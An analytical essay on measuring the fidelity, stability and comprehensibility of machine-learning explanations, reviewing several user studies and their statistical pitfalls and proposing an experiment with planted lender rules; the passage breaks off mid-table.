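If people could tell when an explanation was unfaithful or unstable, their reactions might serve as a rough check on fidelity and stability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*. Thirty people saw explanations of a model that predicted students' grades from ten features, such as study time and absences. The researchers edited LIME and SHAP explanations by hand so that high-fidelity ones matched the features' overall importance to the model and low-fidelity ones departed from it a lot. In other tasks, people saw how a LIME explanation changed after two small changes to a student's data, and the researchers made the explanation either fairly stable or very unstable.

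They measured trust in two ways. One was a questionnaire with statements such as "The ML explanation system is trustworthy". The other, which they call behaviour-based trust, was the share of a person's decisions that were appropriate. The results were:

| Comparison | Questionnaire | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| High against low fidelity | No significant difference | No significant difference |
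| Either against no explanation | No significant difference | Better with an explanation |
| High against low stability | No significant difference | Better with high stability |

The second measure is closer to a test of performance than of trust, because someone who distrusts a bad explanation, ignores it and makes a good prediction would score highly on it. The stability result may therefore mean that people make better predictions when explanations are stable. That would be a finding about whether explanations help people, and the questionnaire results provide no evidence that trust played a part.

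Trust is also a poor measure of comprehension. Someone who fully understands an explanation may trust the model less after learning, for example, that it predicts grades mainly from the school a student attends. Someone else may trust the model more because the chart looks professional.

Wang and colleagues found no sign that participants noticed low fidelity, but they didn't ask about it directly and could have missed a moderate effect. Their tests for fidelity also seem to treat the 30 participants, who each did every kind of task, as 90 separate people, which usually makes real differences harder to detect. They defined high fidelity as agreement with the features' overall importance, which can be wrong for an individual student. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which low-fidelity text explanations reduced trust.

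Stability is probably easier to notice than fidelity. A reader can see instability by comparing two explanations, which the stability tasks allowed, but needs evidence about the model to see infidelity. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, people who see an odd explanation can't tell whether the explainer or the model is faulty. If a heatmap for a picture of a bird highlights the sky, the explainer may have failed, or the model may really be using the sky. A heatmap that highlights the bird doesn't show that the model is sound either, because a faulty explainer could produce it even if the model uses the sky.

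### Fluent explanations

Explanations in ordinary language make this problem worse, because readers can check them in many ways that don't involve the model. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, and a language model generates the explanation that their income is too low for the size of the loan. The applicant can confirm that their income is low and that lenders care about income, but the explanation is still wrong about why the model rejected them.

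In the same example, plausibility can rise while fidelity stays the same. A better writer could give the exact ratio of loan to income, acknowledge the applicant's good payment history and explain why it wasn't enough. Each addition makes the explanation more convincing, but the real reason for the decision is still the postcode. If developers train a language model on people's ratings of its explanations, and the raters see only the text, the training rewards such additions whether or not the explanation is faithful.

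Zaman and Srivastava's edited models would make a good test of whether readers can detect this. Two of them, for example, output that Paris is not the capital of France, but for different reasons. Readers who saw only that answer and the two possible explanations should do no better than guessing which explanation is right. If they could also ask the model which city is the capital, many would probably choose correctly. They would then be relying on evidence about the model's behaviour, so an experiment has to report what its readers could see besides the explanation.

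Sometimes people have the information they need and still don't use it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of what the researchers described as an algorithm. Its suitability scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw bar charts of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected each score.

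When a score was too low, the chart was biased in the same direction. One chart showed English skills and a final grade counting against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English and an above-average grade. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have spotted the mistake, and Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to help people spot such mistakes.

People who saw the charts rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, averaging 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 for people who didn't. But they were no more likely to find the inaccurate scores unexpected, and their own ratings stayed closer to those scores than other people's did. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. The finding about people's own ratings comes from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted in advance that explanations might persuade people instead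 of informing them.

The experiment used simple charts, and written explanations may not have the same effect, although Hunsicker and colleagues warn that large language models are very good at producing explanations that seem plausible. The experiment also didn't test low fidelity, because the charts agreed with the scores they explained. If an algorithm really did count fluent English against an applicant, a chart showing this would be correct. Measuring the chart's fidelity would have revealed no problem, and participants' ratings of their own understanding would have counted in its favour.

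## Why do questionnaires struggle to separate the qualities people rate?

People often form one overall impression of an explanation, which can influence their answers to every question about it. They also tend to lack the information needed to rate fidelity or stability separately, so they have little besides that impression to base their ratings on.

### Five scales that behave like one

Naveed and colleagues, who reported the correlation of 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, studied explanations of why an AI system had labelled online product reviews as real or fake. They recruited 166 people through the survey platform Prolific and showed every participant six reviews, with two explanations for each. One was a short list of reasons written by ChatGPT, which had also classified the review. The other highlighted the words that had most influenced a different classifier.

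For each review, participants compared the two explanations on 13 statements, such as "I found the explanation easier to understand". Three statements measured understandability, and two each measured satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (the mental effort an explanation takes). Participants answered on a five-point scale from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting", producing 996 sets of answers. On average, they preferred ChatGPT's explanations on all six measures.

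Each scale was acceptably reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.71 and 0.88. But the estimated correlations between the constructs were very high, except for those with cognitive load:

| | Und. | Sat. | Trust | Dec. | Pers. | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | (0.84) | | | | | |
| Satisfaction | 0.99 | (0.87) | | | | |
| Trust | 0.97 | 0.95 | (0.84) | | | |
| Decision support | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | (0.86) | | |
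| Persuasiveness | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | (0.76) | |
| Cognitive load | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.21 | (0.89) |

The figures in brackets are the square roots of each scale's average variance extracted (AVE). Two scales pass the Fornell–Larcker test if their correlation is below both of their bracketed figures. The five pairs that include cognitive load pass, and the other ten fail.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratios (HTMT) lead to the same conclusion. All ten failing pairs have ratios above 0.85, and seven have ratios above 0.90. The ratios add little evidence, though, because they never differ from the correlations in the table by more than 0.01.

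All these figures are corrected for unreliability, but they would be high even without the correction. The understandability and satisfaction scales have reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.86, so their uncorrected correlation must have been about 0.99 × √(0.88 × 0.86), or 0.86, which is close to the highest that two scales with these reliabilities could reach.

### Reasons for keeping the scales apart

Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that discriminant validity was insufficient but still report the six scales separately. They defend this by arguing that each scale is reliable and has good convergent validity, and that earlier research treats the constructs as conceptually distinct and useful for designing explanations.

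Reliability and convergent validity within each scale do not show whether the scales are distinct. Suppose eleven questions all measured the same thing, and every pair correlated at 0.70. If we split them at random into one scale of three questions and four scales of two, alpha would be 0.875 for the longer scale and 0.82 for the others, and every scale would have an AVE of 0.70. These figures are close to the published ones for four of the five overlapping scales, even though all five of our scales would measure the same thing.

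Understanding an explanation is different from being satisfied with it, as earlier research argues. An applicant can understand exactly why a bank refused a loan and still be dissatisfied with the explanation. But this distinction doesn't show that these particular questionnaire statements measured the two separately.

Naveed and colleagues sensibly treat the ranking of the six scales as provisional, but they maintain that their main conclusion holds because each dimension "independently favored language-based explanations". However, five scales correlate so strongly that their favourable results are close to one result reported five times. The study is good evidence that people preferred ChatGPT's explanations, but much weaker evidence that those explanations had separate advantages in understandability, trust and decision support.

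### Is it a halo effect?

Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to a halo effect, which they say is common when people evaluate something they have just used. They didn't test this, but the wording of their statements offers some support. One trust statement is that the explanation "made me believe the AI made the right decision", and one persuasiveness statement is that it "convinced me more that the review was (not) fake". When the AI has labelled a review as fake, these mean nearly the same thing. Yet trust and persuasiveness correlate at 0.88, while understandability and satisfaction, whose statements have less in common, correlate at 0.99. If similar wording were the main cause of the overlap, we would expect trust and persuasiveness to have the higher correlation.

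A halo effect is one source of common method variance, which is variation that ratings share because of how researchers collected them. Others include answering habits, such as favouring the ends of the scale. We can think of each rating as a sum:

rating = opinion of the quality + overall impression + answering habits + random error

People's overall impression and answering habits affect their ratings on every scale. If these account for 97 per cent of the non-random variance in each of two scales, the correlation between the scales, corrected for random error, will be 0.97 even when people's opinions of the two qualities are unrelated.

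The comparative format probably increased the overlap. Participants rated how much better one explanation was than the other, never either one by itself. Someone who prefers lists of reasons to coloured words could answer most of the statements on that basis. The highlighted version also showed the review in lower case without punctuation, which may have lowered its ratings on every scale.

Asking participants to compare two explanations can also hide real distinctions. Suppose one participant finds both explanations clear but untrustworthy, and another finds both confusing but trusts them. Both would answer "about the same" for understandability and for trust, so the data would not show their opposite opinions.

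The repeated ratings raise another problem because the correlations pool differences between people with differences between reviews. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance in both understandability and trust came from how strongly each person preferred ChatGPT's explanations in general. The pooled correlation would then be 0.80 even if no participant's two ratings moved together from one review to the next. The real correlations are so high that this effect could fully explain them only if nearly all the variance was between people. Naveed and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the correlations within each person.

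Their significance tests also treat the 996 sets of answers as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. This hardly affects the main finding. If answers from the same person correlated at 0.5, the test statistic for understandability would fall from 41 to about 22, which is still highly significant.

### Why cognitive load looks different

The low correlations for cognitive load seem to show that participants could distinguish at least this quality from the rest, but the wording of its two statements may also have lowered the correlations. They were the only statements where agreeing meant a worse rating, such as "It was more mentally demanding to understand the explanation." Participants who preferred ChatGPT's explanations had to switch to the other end of the scale, and some may not have noticed that they needed to.

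We can estimate how much missing the reversal could affect the results. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour ChatGPT, the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and, after reversing the scores, 0.83 for cognitive load. Suppose the cognitive load statements measured only understandability, in reverse, and people missed the reversal in 18 per cent of cases, whatever their preference. The average for cognitive load would then be about 0.84, almost the same as the observed 0.83. Its correlation with understandability would drop from 1 to about 0.46, much of the way to the observed 0.33.

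This doesn't show that participants misread the statements. Naveed and colleagues excluded 26 people who failed attention checks, although someone can pass one and still misread a reversed statement. The difference may also be real. Some participants described ChatGPT's explanations as too long or repetitive, so they may have found the explanations clearer but more work to read.

### What can a rater know about fidelity?

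As Naveed and colleagues acknowledge, their study didn't measure fidelity or stability. It also had no scale for perceived fidelity or perceived stability (a person's impression of how consistent the explanations are). The closest statement, that the explanation "made the AI's decision-making process more transparent", counted towards understandability. We therefore can't tell from the results whether people's ratings of fidelity, stability and comprehensibility could be told apart.

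Adding a question about fidelity would not have fixed this, as one of the six reviews illustrates. Participants imagined that they were choosing an e-book and read a garbled review that kept repeating that some men were in a bar. ChatGPT labelled it fake, giving as one reason that it never mentioned the Kindle's screen or battery life, which is a poor reason to doubt a review of a book. A participant who noticed this would probably give the explanation a low rating for fidelity, but the explanation would still be accurate if ChatGPT did rely on the missing details.

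To find out, someone would have to add a sentence about battery life to the review and see whether the label changed, which the participants couldn't do. They could still say how well the explanation seemed to reflect the AI's reasoning, but their answers would depend on whether the reasons were sensible, how well ChatGPT expressed them and how much they already trusted it. The same factors affect ratings of understandability and satisfaction, so a question about perceived fidelity could easily become another measure of the overall impression.

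The design of the explanations makes this more likely. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then instructed ChatGPT to explain its labels using the kinds of clue those people had mentioned. In a further prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". They say they weren't trying to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. High ratings for trust and persuasiveness may therefore show that ChatGPT followed its instructions well, whatever its labels were based on.

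### Why one encounter says little about stability

Participants in the fake-review study never saw ChatGPT explain the same review twice or explain a slightly edited version, so they had no suitable pair of explanations to compare.

Seeing explanations of six different reviews is a poor substitute. ChatGPT gave all its explanations a similar layout and began most of them by announcing several "red flags" or "strong signs". A participant might reasonably have called them very consistent, but only the presentation was clearly consistent. ChatGPT treated a misspelling as a sign of a real customer in two explanations, but treated awkward grammar and punctuation as a sign of a fake in another.

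Even this doesn't prove that the explanations were unstable, since a misspelling and choppy sentences may be different kinds of evidence. A proper test would add a misspelling to the fake review and check whether ChatGPT then cited it as a sign of a real customer. Without such a comparison, ratings of stability probably reflect how uniform the explanations look.

### Giving raters a reference explanation

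In *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the fidelity and interpretability of GPT-4's explanations of why pizzas arrived late, why parking fines took so long to process and why loan offers were delayed. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on 18 statements. Nine were about fidelity, which covered completeness, soundness and "causability" (whether the explanation gives the reasons for what happened). The other nine were about interpretability, which covered clarity, compactness and comprehensibility. The questionnaire did not cover robustness, although the literature they reviewed did.

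Participants also saw a reference explanation from the researchers, which they could compare with GPT-4's. However, Fahland and colleagues define fidelity as faithfulness to "the condition explained", such as the late pizza, and not to the model. A match with the reference gives participants good reason to think GPT-4's explanation is right about the pizza, but doesn't show them how GPT-4 arrived at it.

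Before the survey, 15 judges sorted the statements by the quality each seemed to describe. Based on the published table, they put a statement about fidelity or interpretability in the correct one of those two groups about 83 per cent of the time, so people can mostly tell the wordings apart. But the judges weren't rating an explanation, so their overall impression of one couldn't affect their answers. Someone who distinguishes "truthful" from "clear" when sorting might still give both the same score when rating an explanation they like.

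Fahland and colleagues then ran a separate factor analysis of 47 participants' answers for each of the six dimensions, and found a single factor every time. This shows, for example, that answers to the three statements about clarity are correlated, but it can't show that clarity is distinct from soundness. Testing that would require analysing the statements about both together.

Their experiment provides better evidence. They gave GPT-4 different background information for two groups of participants, who then rated the resulting explanations:

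| Topic | Fidelity, group 1 | Fidelity, group 2 | Interpretability, group 1 | Interpretability, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | 4.44 | 3.86 | 3.98 | 4.16 |
| Parking fines | 3.23 | 3.71 | 3.63 | 2.56 |
| Loan offers | 4.05 | 3.62 | 3.31 | 3.25 |

For pizza delivery and parking fines, the group that gave higher ratings for fidelity gave lower ratings for interpretability. A halo effect alone would move both ratings in the same direction. Fahland and colleagues conclude that extra information improves perceived fidelity but reduces interpretability.

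The evidence for this trade-off is thin. Of the six differences in the table, only the one in interpretability for parking fines was statistically significant. Fahland and colleagues report significant results for all six after adding participants' trust and curiosity as predictors, but those results are for each statistical model as a whole. Such a model can be significant because trust predicts the ratings, even if the extra information made no difference.

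Trust predicted both ratings for all three topics. For loan offers, it accounted for 54 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variance in fidelity and 42 per cent in interpretability. This alone would make the two ratings correlate at about √(0.54 × 0.42), or 0.48. But participants rated their trust after reading the explanation, and one of the trust statements was about confidence in the explanations, so we can't treat trust as an attitude they held before reading it.

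### Four dimensions and one factor

Researchers sometimes divide a questionnaire into several dimensions without testing whether people's ratings distinguish them. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) divides 18 statements into learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. In a test of the questionnaire, 238 people rated either a good or a deliberately poor version of a system that explained course recommendations or decisions on welfare applications.

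An exploratory analysis found one dominant factor. Wijekoon and colleagues then fitted a model with four factors and interpreted the high loadings as evidence that the four dimensions underpin the overall score. But the loadings could be just as high if the four factors correlated perfectly.

They also report "discriminant validity", but they use the term to mean that the questionnaire distinguishes good experiences from poor ones. This is another jingle error by the definitions used so far. The questionnaire did distinguish them, with average totals of 71 and 58 out of 90, but a single question about whether people liked the system might have done the same.

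The loadings of individual statements on the dominant factor are more informative. The highest, 0.84, belongs to a broad statement that the experience answered all of the person's "explanation needs". The lowest, 0.59, belongs to a statement about understanding how the AI system works. The second lowest, 0.61, belongs to "The explanations received throughout the experience were consistent", which is close to a measure of perceived stability. This suggests that an overall impression has less influence on answers to specific questions than to broad ones, although people could judge consistency only within the experience they had just had.

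### When ratings do separate

The clearest separation comes from a questionnaire about features instead of explanations. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* that people can't understand an explanation unless they understand the features it mentions. They asked 1,440 people to each rate three features from a set of nine that included credit score, body mass index and tumour stage. They used half of the participants' ratings to develop the questionnaire and the other half to test it.

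The final version has two factors. One covers understanding, with statements such as "I know what this feature measures." The other covers the feature's relation to the outcome, with statements that the feature is important, should be used for the prediction and has a fair influence. The factors correlated at 0.48 for numerical features and about 0.65 for categorical ones. A single-factor model fitted much worse in both cases and, more importantly, both correlations are well below 0.8.

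The two factors probably separate because the statements are about different things and people know something about both. Someone can know what body mass index measures and still think it is an unfair basis for a decision. The features also varied a good deal, from familiar ones like debt to a job applicant's "personality score", whereas participants in the fake-review study compared the same two formats every time.

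Rossberg and colleagues removed any statement that was strongly related to more than one factor, which explains some of the separation. This is normal when developing a questionnaire, but the correlations therefore describe only the statements that were kept. Even after this selection, the final version combines two sections that the draft kept separate, one on understanding a feature and one on understanding how it is measured.

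The draft also had a section called "faithfulness". The final version keeps three statements about the feature's relation to the outcome, which cover whether the feature matters, should be used and is fair. None of them covers whether a particular model uses the feature. The questionnaire therefore separates understanding from approval, but it does not separate comprehensibility from fidelity.

### When almost everyone is satisfied

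Questionnaires can't separate qualities well if the ratings hardly vary. *Explainable Fuzzy Learner Modelling and Learning Analytics for Human-Centered Teacher Decision Support* (Papachristou, Troussas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a digital teaching assistant that 117 vocational students used for three months. All but five students (95.7 per cent) gave a favourable answer about the usefulness of its feedback, and all but six (94.9 per cent) about how helpful it was to interact with its AI assistant.

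If we count each answer only as favourable or not, the correlation between the two ratings depends on how much these small groups overlap. It is about 0.91 if all five students who were not favourable about the feedback are among the six, and about −0.05 if no student is in both groups. A few students could therefore determine whether usefulness and helpfulness look like the same quality.

Students' previous familiarity with digital learning tools may also have influenced all of their answers. Papachristou and colleagues found that it was associated with ratings on all seven dimensions of their questionnaire. Students who are comfortable with such tools may well find this one clearer and more useful, so the association isn't necessarily an error. But differences in familiarity would still make ratings of different qualities correlate, even though everyone used the same system.

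### Asking people about systems they know

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, allowed for much more variation by asking 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they had chosen themselves and already used. He then estimated a chain of associations from explainability and transparency to understanding, trust and reliance. Trust predicted "trust calibration" (coefficient 0.63), and trust calibration predicted reliance (0.60).

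Each of these coefficients is also a correlation, because the model has only one predictor at that step. If the scales had reliabilities of 0.85, correcting for noise would raise the correlations to about 0.74 and 0.71. Both are still much lower than the correlations of up to 0.99 in the fake-review study. The difference could come from the variety of systems, people's greater experience with them or the wording of the questions.

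The other coefficients are weaker evidence of whether people separate the qualities. Explainability and transparency predicted understanding with coefficients of 0.35 and 0.30, but each coefficient measures an association with the other predictors held constant, so both values could occur even if ratings of explainability and transparency correlated at 0.9. The model assumes that the constructs are separate and estimates how they are connected. "Cognitive transparency" has no questions of its own, and Rehman uses it only as a name for the first part of the chain.

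People who have used a system for months have a better basis for rating its stability than someone who has seen it once, because they may have asked the same question twice and received different explanations. Familiarity helps less with qualities that depend on facts users can't see. Rehman measures trust calibration by asking people whether their trust matches the system's performance, and acknowledges that their answers may be wrong. Someone who never discovers the system's mistakes could report excellent calibration while trusting it far too much.

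## What can a high correlation mean, and how could a study find out?

In the fake-review study by Naveed and colleagues, ratings of qualities as different as satisfaction and understandability correlated at up to 0.99. A correlation this high can arise in at least seven ways. To decide between them, researchers have to change part of the study, such as the rating method or the set of explainers, and check whether the correlation stays high.

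### One quality, one method or a shared ingredient

The simplest explanation for a high correlation is that the two scales measure the same quality under different names. If so, the correlation should stay close to 1 for every audience, set of explainers and method of measurement, and nothing should change one score without changing the other. Rönkkö and Cho advise researchers to suspect this first and to compare the definitions of the two constructs before looking for statistical faults. Fidelity and comprehensibility clearly differ by definition, but it is less clear that perceived fidelity and self-rated understanding do, because both are a reader's impressions of the same explanation.

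Two ratings may also correlate just because both are ratings. Researchers can check this by replacing one rating with a test. Suppose perceived fidelity correlates at 0.95 with self-rated understanding but at only 0.20 with scores on content questions. The shared rating method probably produced most of the 0.95, as long as the content questions measure comprehension well. Scores that were mostly noise would also correlate weakly with perceived fidelity.

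Two measures sometimes correlate because one also captures part of what the other measures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores an explanation by how much it helps a predictor anticipate the model's behaviour. An explanation that is true but hard to follow would score badly, so this fidelity score partly measures comprehensibility and should correlate with forward simulation. On a dataset of moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30.4 per cent. They made the predictions worse, either because they misdescribed the model or because the predictor misread them. We could test for this overlap by rewriting the explanations more clearly without changing what they claim, which would leave a pure fidelity score unchanged.

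The same problem affects questionnaires when a statement reflects two qualities, and it inflates the estimated correlation between them. In simulations by Rönkkö and Cho, the estimates returned to about the true value when the statistical model linked each of those statements to both qualities. In practice, it is hard to know which statements to link.

### Causes and common causes

Two ratings can correlate because one quality influences the other. An applicant who easily follows an explanation may be more likely to believe that it gives the bank's real reasons. If so, clearer wording should raise perceived fidelity, but replacing a false reason with a true one need not raise self-rated understanding. If the two scales measured a single quality, both changes would affect both ratings. These two interpretations are harder to tell apart if each quality influences the other.

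A third factor may also affect both scores. For computed scores, the model's simplicity or smoothness is an obvious candidate. The running example shows this if we change the model to 2·x1 + c·x2·x3, where c sets the strength of the interaction. At (1, 1, 1), the infidelity of the Shapley values over all seven removals is c²/7, and their Lipschitz ratio when x3 moves to 1.1 is about 0.71·c. A larger c makes both scores worse, so they would correlate strongly across models with different values of c, even with the same explainer.

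*Faithful to What?* (2025) measures how closely a linear surrogate reproduces a neural network's output, and treats the result as a score for how linear the network is. A high score may therefore reflect the network's linearity more than the explainer's quality. If simplicity is the common cause, the correlation should shrink when we compare only models that are equally smooth. Using a single model may not control for smoothness, since a model can be smoother around some inputs than others.

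When two ratings correlate, the common cause may be the model's accuracy. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked 327 people to label tweets as offensive or not with a classifier's help. The study had nine conditions, which combined three levels of classifier accuracy with three kinds of explanation (faithful, unfaithful and none). We calculate from the published averages that trust and perceived understanding correlate at about 0.97 across these conditions. Accuracy accounts for roughly 86 per cent of the variance in trust between conditions and 79 per cent of the variance in perceived understanding.

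Accuracy even affected how predictable people thought a classifier was. One classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, and another always gave the opposite label, so the two were equally predictable. People who saw no explanations still rated the first at 3.2 for predictability on a five-point scale and the second at 2.1.

A common cause can produce a correlation near 1 only if it accounts for almost all the variation in both ratings. In the pizza-delivery part of the study by Fahland and colleagues, for example, participants' trust alone would have produced a correlation of only about 0.27 between perceived fidelity and interpretability.

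### What the choice of explainers and averaging can hide

A few extreme explainers can create a correlation that doesn't exist among the rest. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, a study of methods for gene data, simulated many groups of measurements with no correlation inside any group. Changing the averages of two groups produced pooled correlations between −0.56 and 0.48. If the groups were explainers, we could detect this effect by recalculating the correlation with one or two explainers left out at a time.

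A narrow choice of explainers can also be misleading. If every explainer in a study is a version of SmoothGrad, fidelity and stability may both depend almost entirely on the amount of smoothing. In that case, the correlation should change when we add other kinds of explainer. With only two explainers, the correlation between average fidelity and average stability is always 1 or −1 unless the explainers tie on either measure, so it provides no useful evidence.

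Averaging can hide a relationship that runs in the opposite direction. Suppose three explainers each write a short, a medium and a long explanation. The longer ones cover more of what the model did but are harder to follow. In the table, the first number is a fidelity score out of 10 and the second is how many of 10 content questions readers answer correctly:

| Explainer | Short | Medium | Long | Average |
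|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Fidelity and comprehensibility have a correlation of 1 across the three explainers' averages, −1 within each explainer, and 0.80 across all nine explanations pooled. C is the best explainer to choose because it has the highest average on both measures. But changing the length of C's explanations improves one measure and worsens the other, and the pooled correlation of 0.80 doesn't show this trade-off.

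This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship across a whole population reverses within its subgroups. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy. People who work faster also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when they hurry.

Kievit and colleagues also describe simulations in which every person varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a one-factor model adequately described the differences between people. So even if one factor explains why some participants rate explanations more highly than others, each participant may still judge fidelity and comprehensibility separately.

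### When two overlapping ratings predict trust

Researchers often want to know which quality drives an outcome such as trust, so they enter ratings of several qualities into one regression. If two predictors correlate at r, the overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by:

variance inflation = 1 / (1 − r²)

When two predictors have correlation r, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − r²), which is about 10 when r is 0.95 and about 50 when r is 0.99. A study would therefore need roughly 10 or 50 times as many participants, respectively, to estimate the effects as precisely as it could with uncorrelated predictors.

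Suppose 100 people rate an explanation. Their trust correlates at 0.70 with self-rated understanding and at 0.66 with perceived fidelity, and those two ratings correlate with each other at 0.95. A regression of trust on both ratings gives coefficients of 0.75 for understanding and −0.05 for fidelity. Only the coefficient for understanding is statistically significant, so a researcher might well report that comprehensibility rather than fidelity drives trust. But the coefficients differ only because the ratings' correlations with trust differ, at 0.70 and 0.66. Swapping those two correlations would reverse the conclusion, and the difference between the coefficients is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

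Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* how often researchers can go wrong by concluding that two predictors differ because one coefficient is significant and the other is not. When the predictors are equally good, the false-alarm rate for this inference typically rises to between 50 and 65 per cent at some sample size. The correct procedure is to test the difference between the coefficients directly.

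A larger sample makes the estimates more precise, but it also makes one common argument more likely to mislead. Researchers sometimes argue that two constructs must be distinct because each predicts an outcome when they control for the other. But if both scales measure a single construct with a reliability of 0.8, and that construct correlates with trust at 0.5, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a study of 300 people has a more than 65 per cent chance of finding that each scale significantly predicts trust when controlling for the other. That chance approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows. Each scale captures some of the construct that the other misses because of noise, so both help to predict trust.

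They recommend models that estimate the constructs and their measurement error together. For a measure with only one score, such as a computed fidelity score, researchers can assume a range of reliabilities and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them. Accounting for measurement error in this way removes the bias from noise but not the variance inflation. The correlation of 0.99 in the fake-review study is already an estimate for the constructs themselves, so the effects of satisfaction and understandability would be very hard to separate in those data, even with these models.

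### What to do with scales that overlap

The most direct remedy is to merge the scales. In the fake-review study, one score for overall preference would describe the eleven overlapping statements more accurately than five separately named scales. It would also be very reliable, with an alpha of 0.96 if the statements correlated at 0.70 on average. However, a merged score can't identify an explanation that is clear but false. Scales that overlap when people compare two particular formats may also be distinct when people compare others.

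A second option is the bifactor model, which keeps the overall impression and the separate qualities in one analysis:

rating = general loading × overall impression + specific loading × one quality + error

*The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* argues for a bifactor model because, in an ordinary model with several factors, similar wording or the habit of answering neighbouring questions alike can look like a distinct quality. The factors in a bifactor model are also uncorrelated, so researchers can use them to predict trust without variance inflation.

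However, *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* warns that a bifactor model has no unique solution if every statement has the same loadings and the general and specific factors both correlate with the outcome. A specific factor can also have almost no variance left after the model accounts for the general factor, as happened with the factor for empathy and helpful behaviour in *Exploring the Dimensionality of the Social Skills Improvement System*. That might mean the scale measured nothing distinct, but bifactor models also tend to fit chance patterns in the data. Most of the scales in the fake-review study have only two statements, which is too few to estimate a separate specific loading for each statement. Even a well-estimated general factor could be a halo effect or a real quality.

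Researchers can instead drop the statements that overlap most, such as one of the two in the fake-review study about whether the AI's decision was right. This works well when the problem is careless wording. But dropping statements can also make a scale more distinct because it no longer covers the quality it is named after. For example, researchers would probably drop the statement about transparency because it could reflect two qualities, but nothing else in that questionnaire comes close to measuring fidelity. Researchers should also test the shortened scales on new participants, because some statements will overlap in one sample by chance.

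The last option is to report separate scores but interpret them cautiously, as Naveed and colleagues did. This lets other researchers compare one scale across studies, but readers will probably still count five favourable scores as five findings. I think the best choice for the fake-review study would have been to base the conclusions on a merged score and publish the separate scores beside it.

None of these remedies can show whether people could tell the qualities apart under better conditions. If the definitions and the statistical model both seem sound, Rönkkö and Cho recommend collecting different data.

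### A study that could separate the qualities

A suitable study needs explanations whose fidelity, stability and presentation vary independently. Two levels of each make a 2 × 2 × 2 design, with eight combinations.

We can build one from two invented lenders with planted truths. The first refuses anyone who has a low income or missed payments. The second ignores both and refuses anyone who has moved recently or made many credit inquiries. Participants read explanations of refusals for applicants with all four problems, whom both lenders would refuse. Each explanation names one reason, and participants see the explainer run twice on each application. For the first lender, the explanations are:

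| Fidelity | Stability | Application 1, two runs | Application 2, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Income, income | Payments, payments |
| High | Low | Income, payments | Payments, income |
| Low | High | Moved, moved | Inquiries, inquiries |
| Low | Low | Moved, inquiries | Inquiries, moved |

The same explanations are used for the second lender, but the ones that were true of the first lender are now false, and the ones that were false are now true. Each reason is therefore true as often as it is false across the two lenders, which keeps fidelity separate from plausibility, even though participants may find income a more convincing reason than a recent move.

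The third factor is presentation. One version might read "We refused this application because the income is too low", while the other would express the same claim in technical codes. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, notes that tone can affect how trustworthy an explanation seems, so both versions should sound equally confident.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that faithfulness measures can rank the same explanations differently, so the study must also state which kind of fidelity it varies. In this design, sufficiency separates the true reasons from the false ones, but comprehensiveness is 0 for all of them, as it was for the film review that contained both "awful" and "dreadful".

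Participants can't judge fidelity from the explanations alone, so they also need to see each lender's decisions on other applicants, including some with only one problem. They would then rate at least three statements each on perceived fidelity, perceived stability and understanding. In behavioural tests, they would identify the reason an explanation gave, say whether the reason changed between runs, and predict how the lender would treat a new applicant.

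Each person could assess four lenders, one for each row of the table. Presentation should vary between people, because anyone who had read the plain version could use it to decode the technical one. A multilevel analysis then separates the sources of each rating:

rating = average + effects of fidelity, stability and presentation + person's tendency + error

Some people give high ratings to everything, so the analysis includes a term for each person's general tendency. Researchers can then calculate how the ratings correlate within people as well as between them. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* explains that learning how a person's responses change requires measuring that person several times.

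### What each view predicts

The eight combinations can exist only because fidelity, stability and presentation are different properties. The one-construct view is therefore most plausible as a claim about people's impressions. It predicts that any change will shift all three ratings in the same proportions, while the three-construct view predicts that each change will mainly affect its own rating. With invented figures in standard deviations, the results might be:

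| Change | Rating | One construct | Three constructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reasons to true ones | Fidelity | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| | Stability | 0.2 | 0 |
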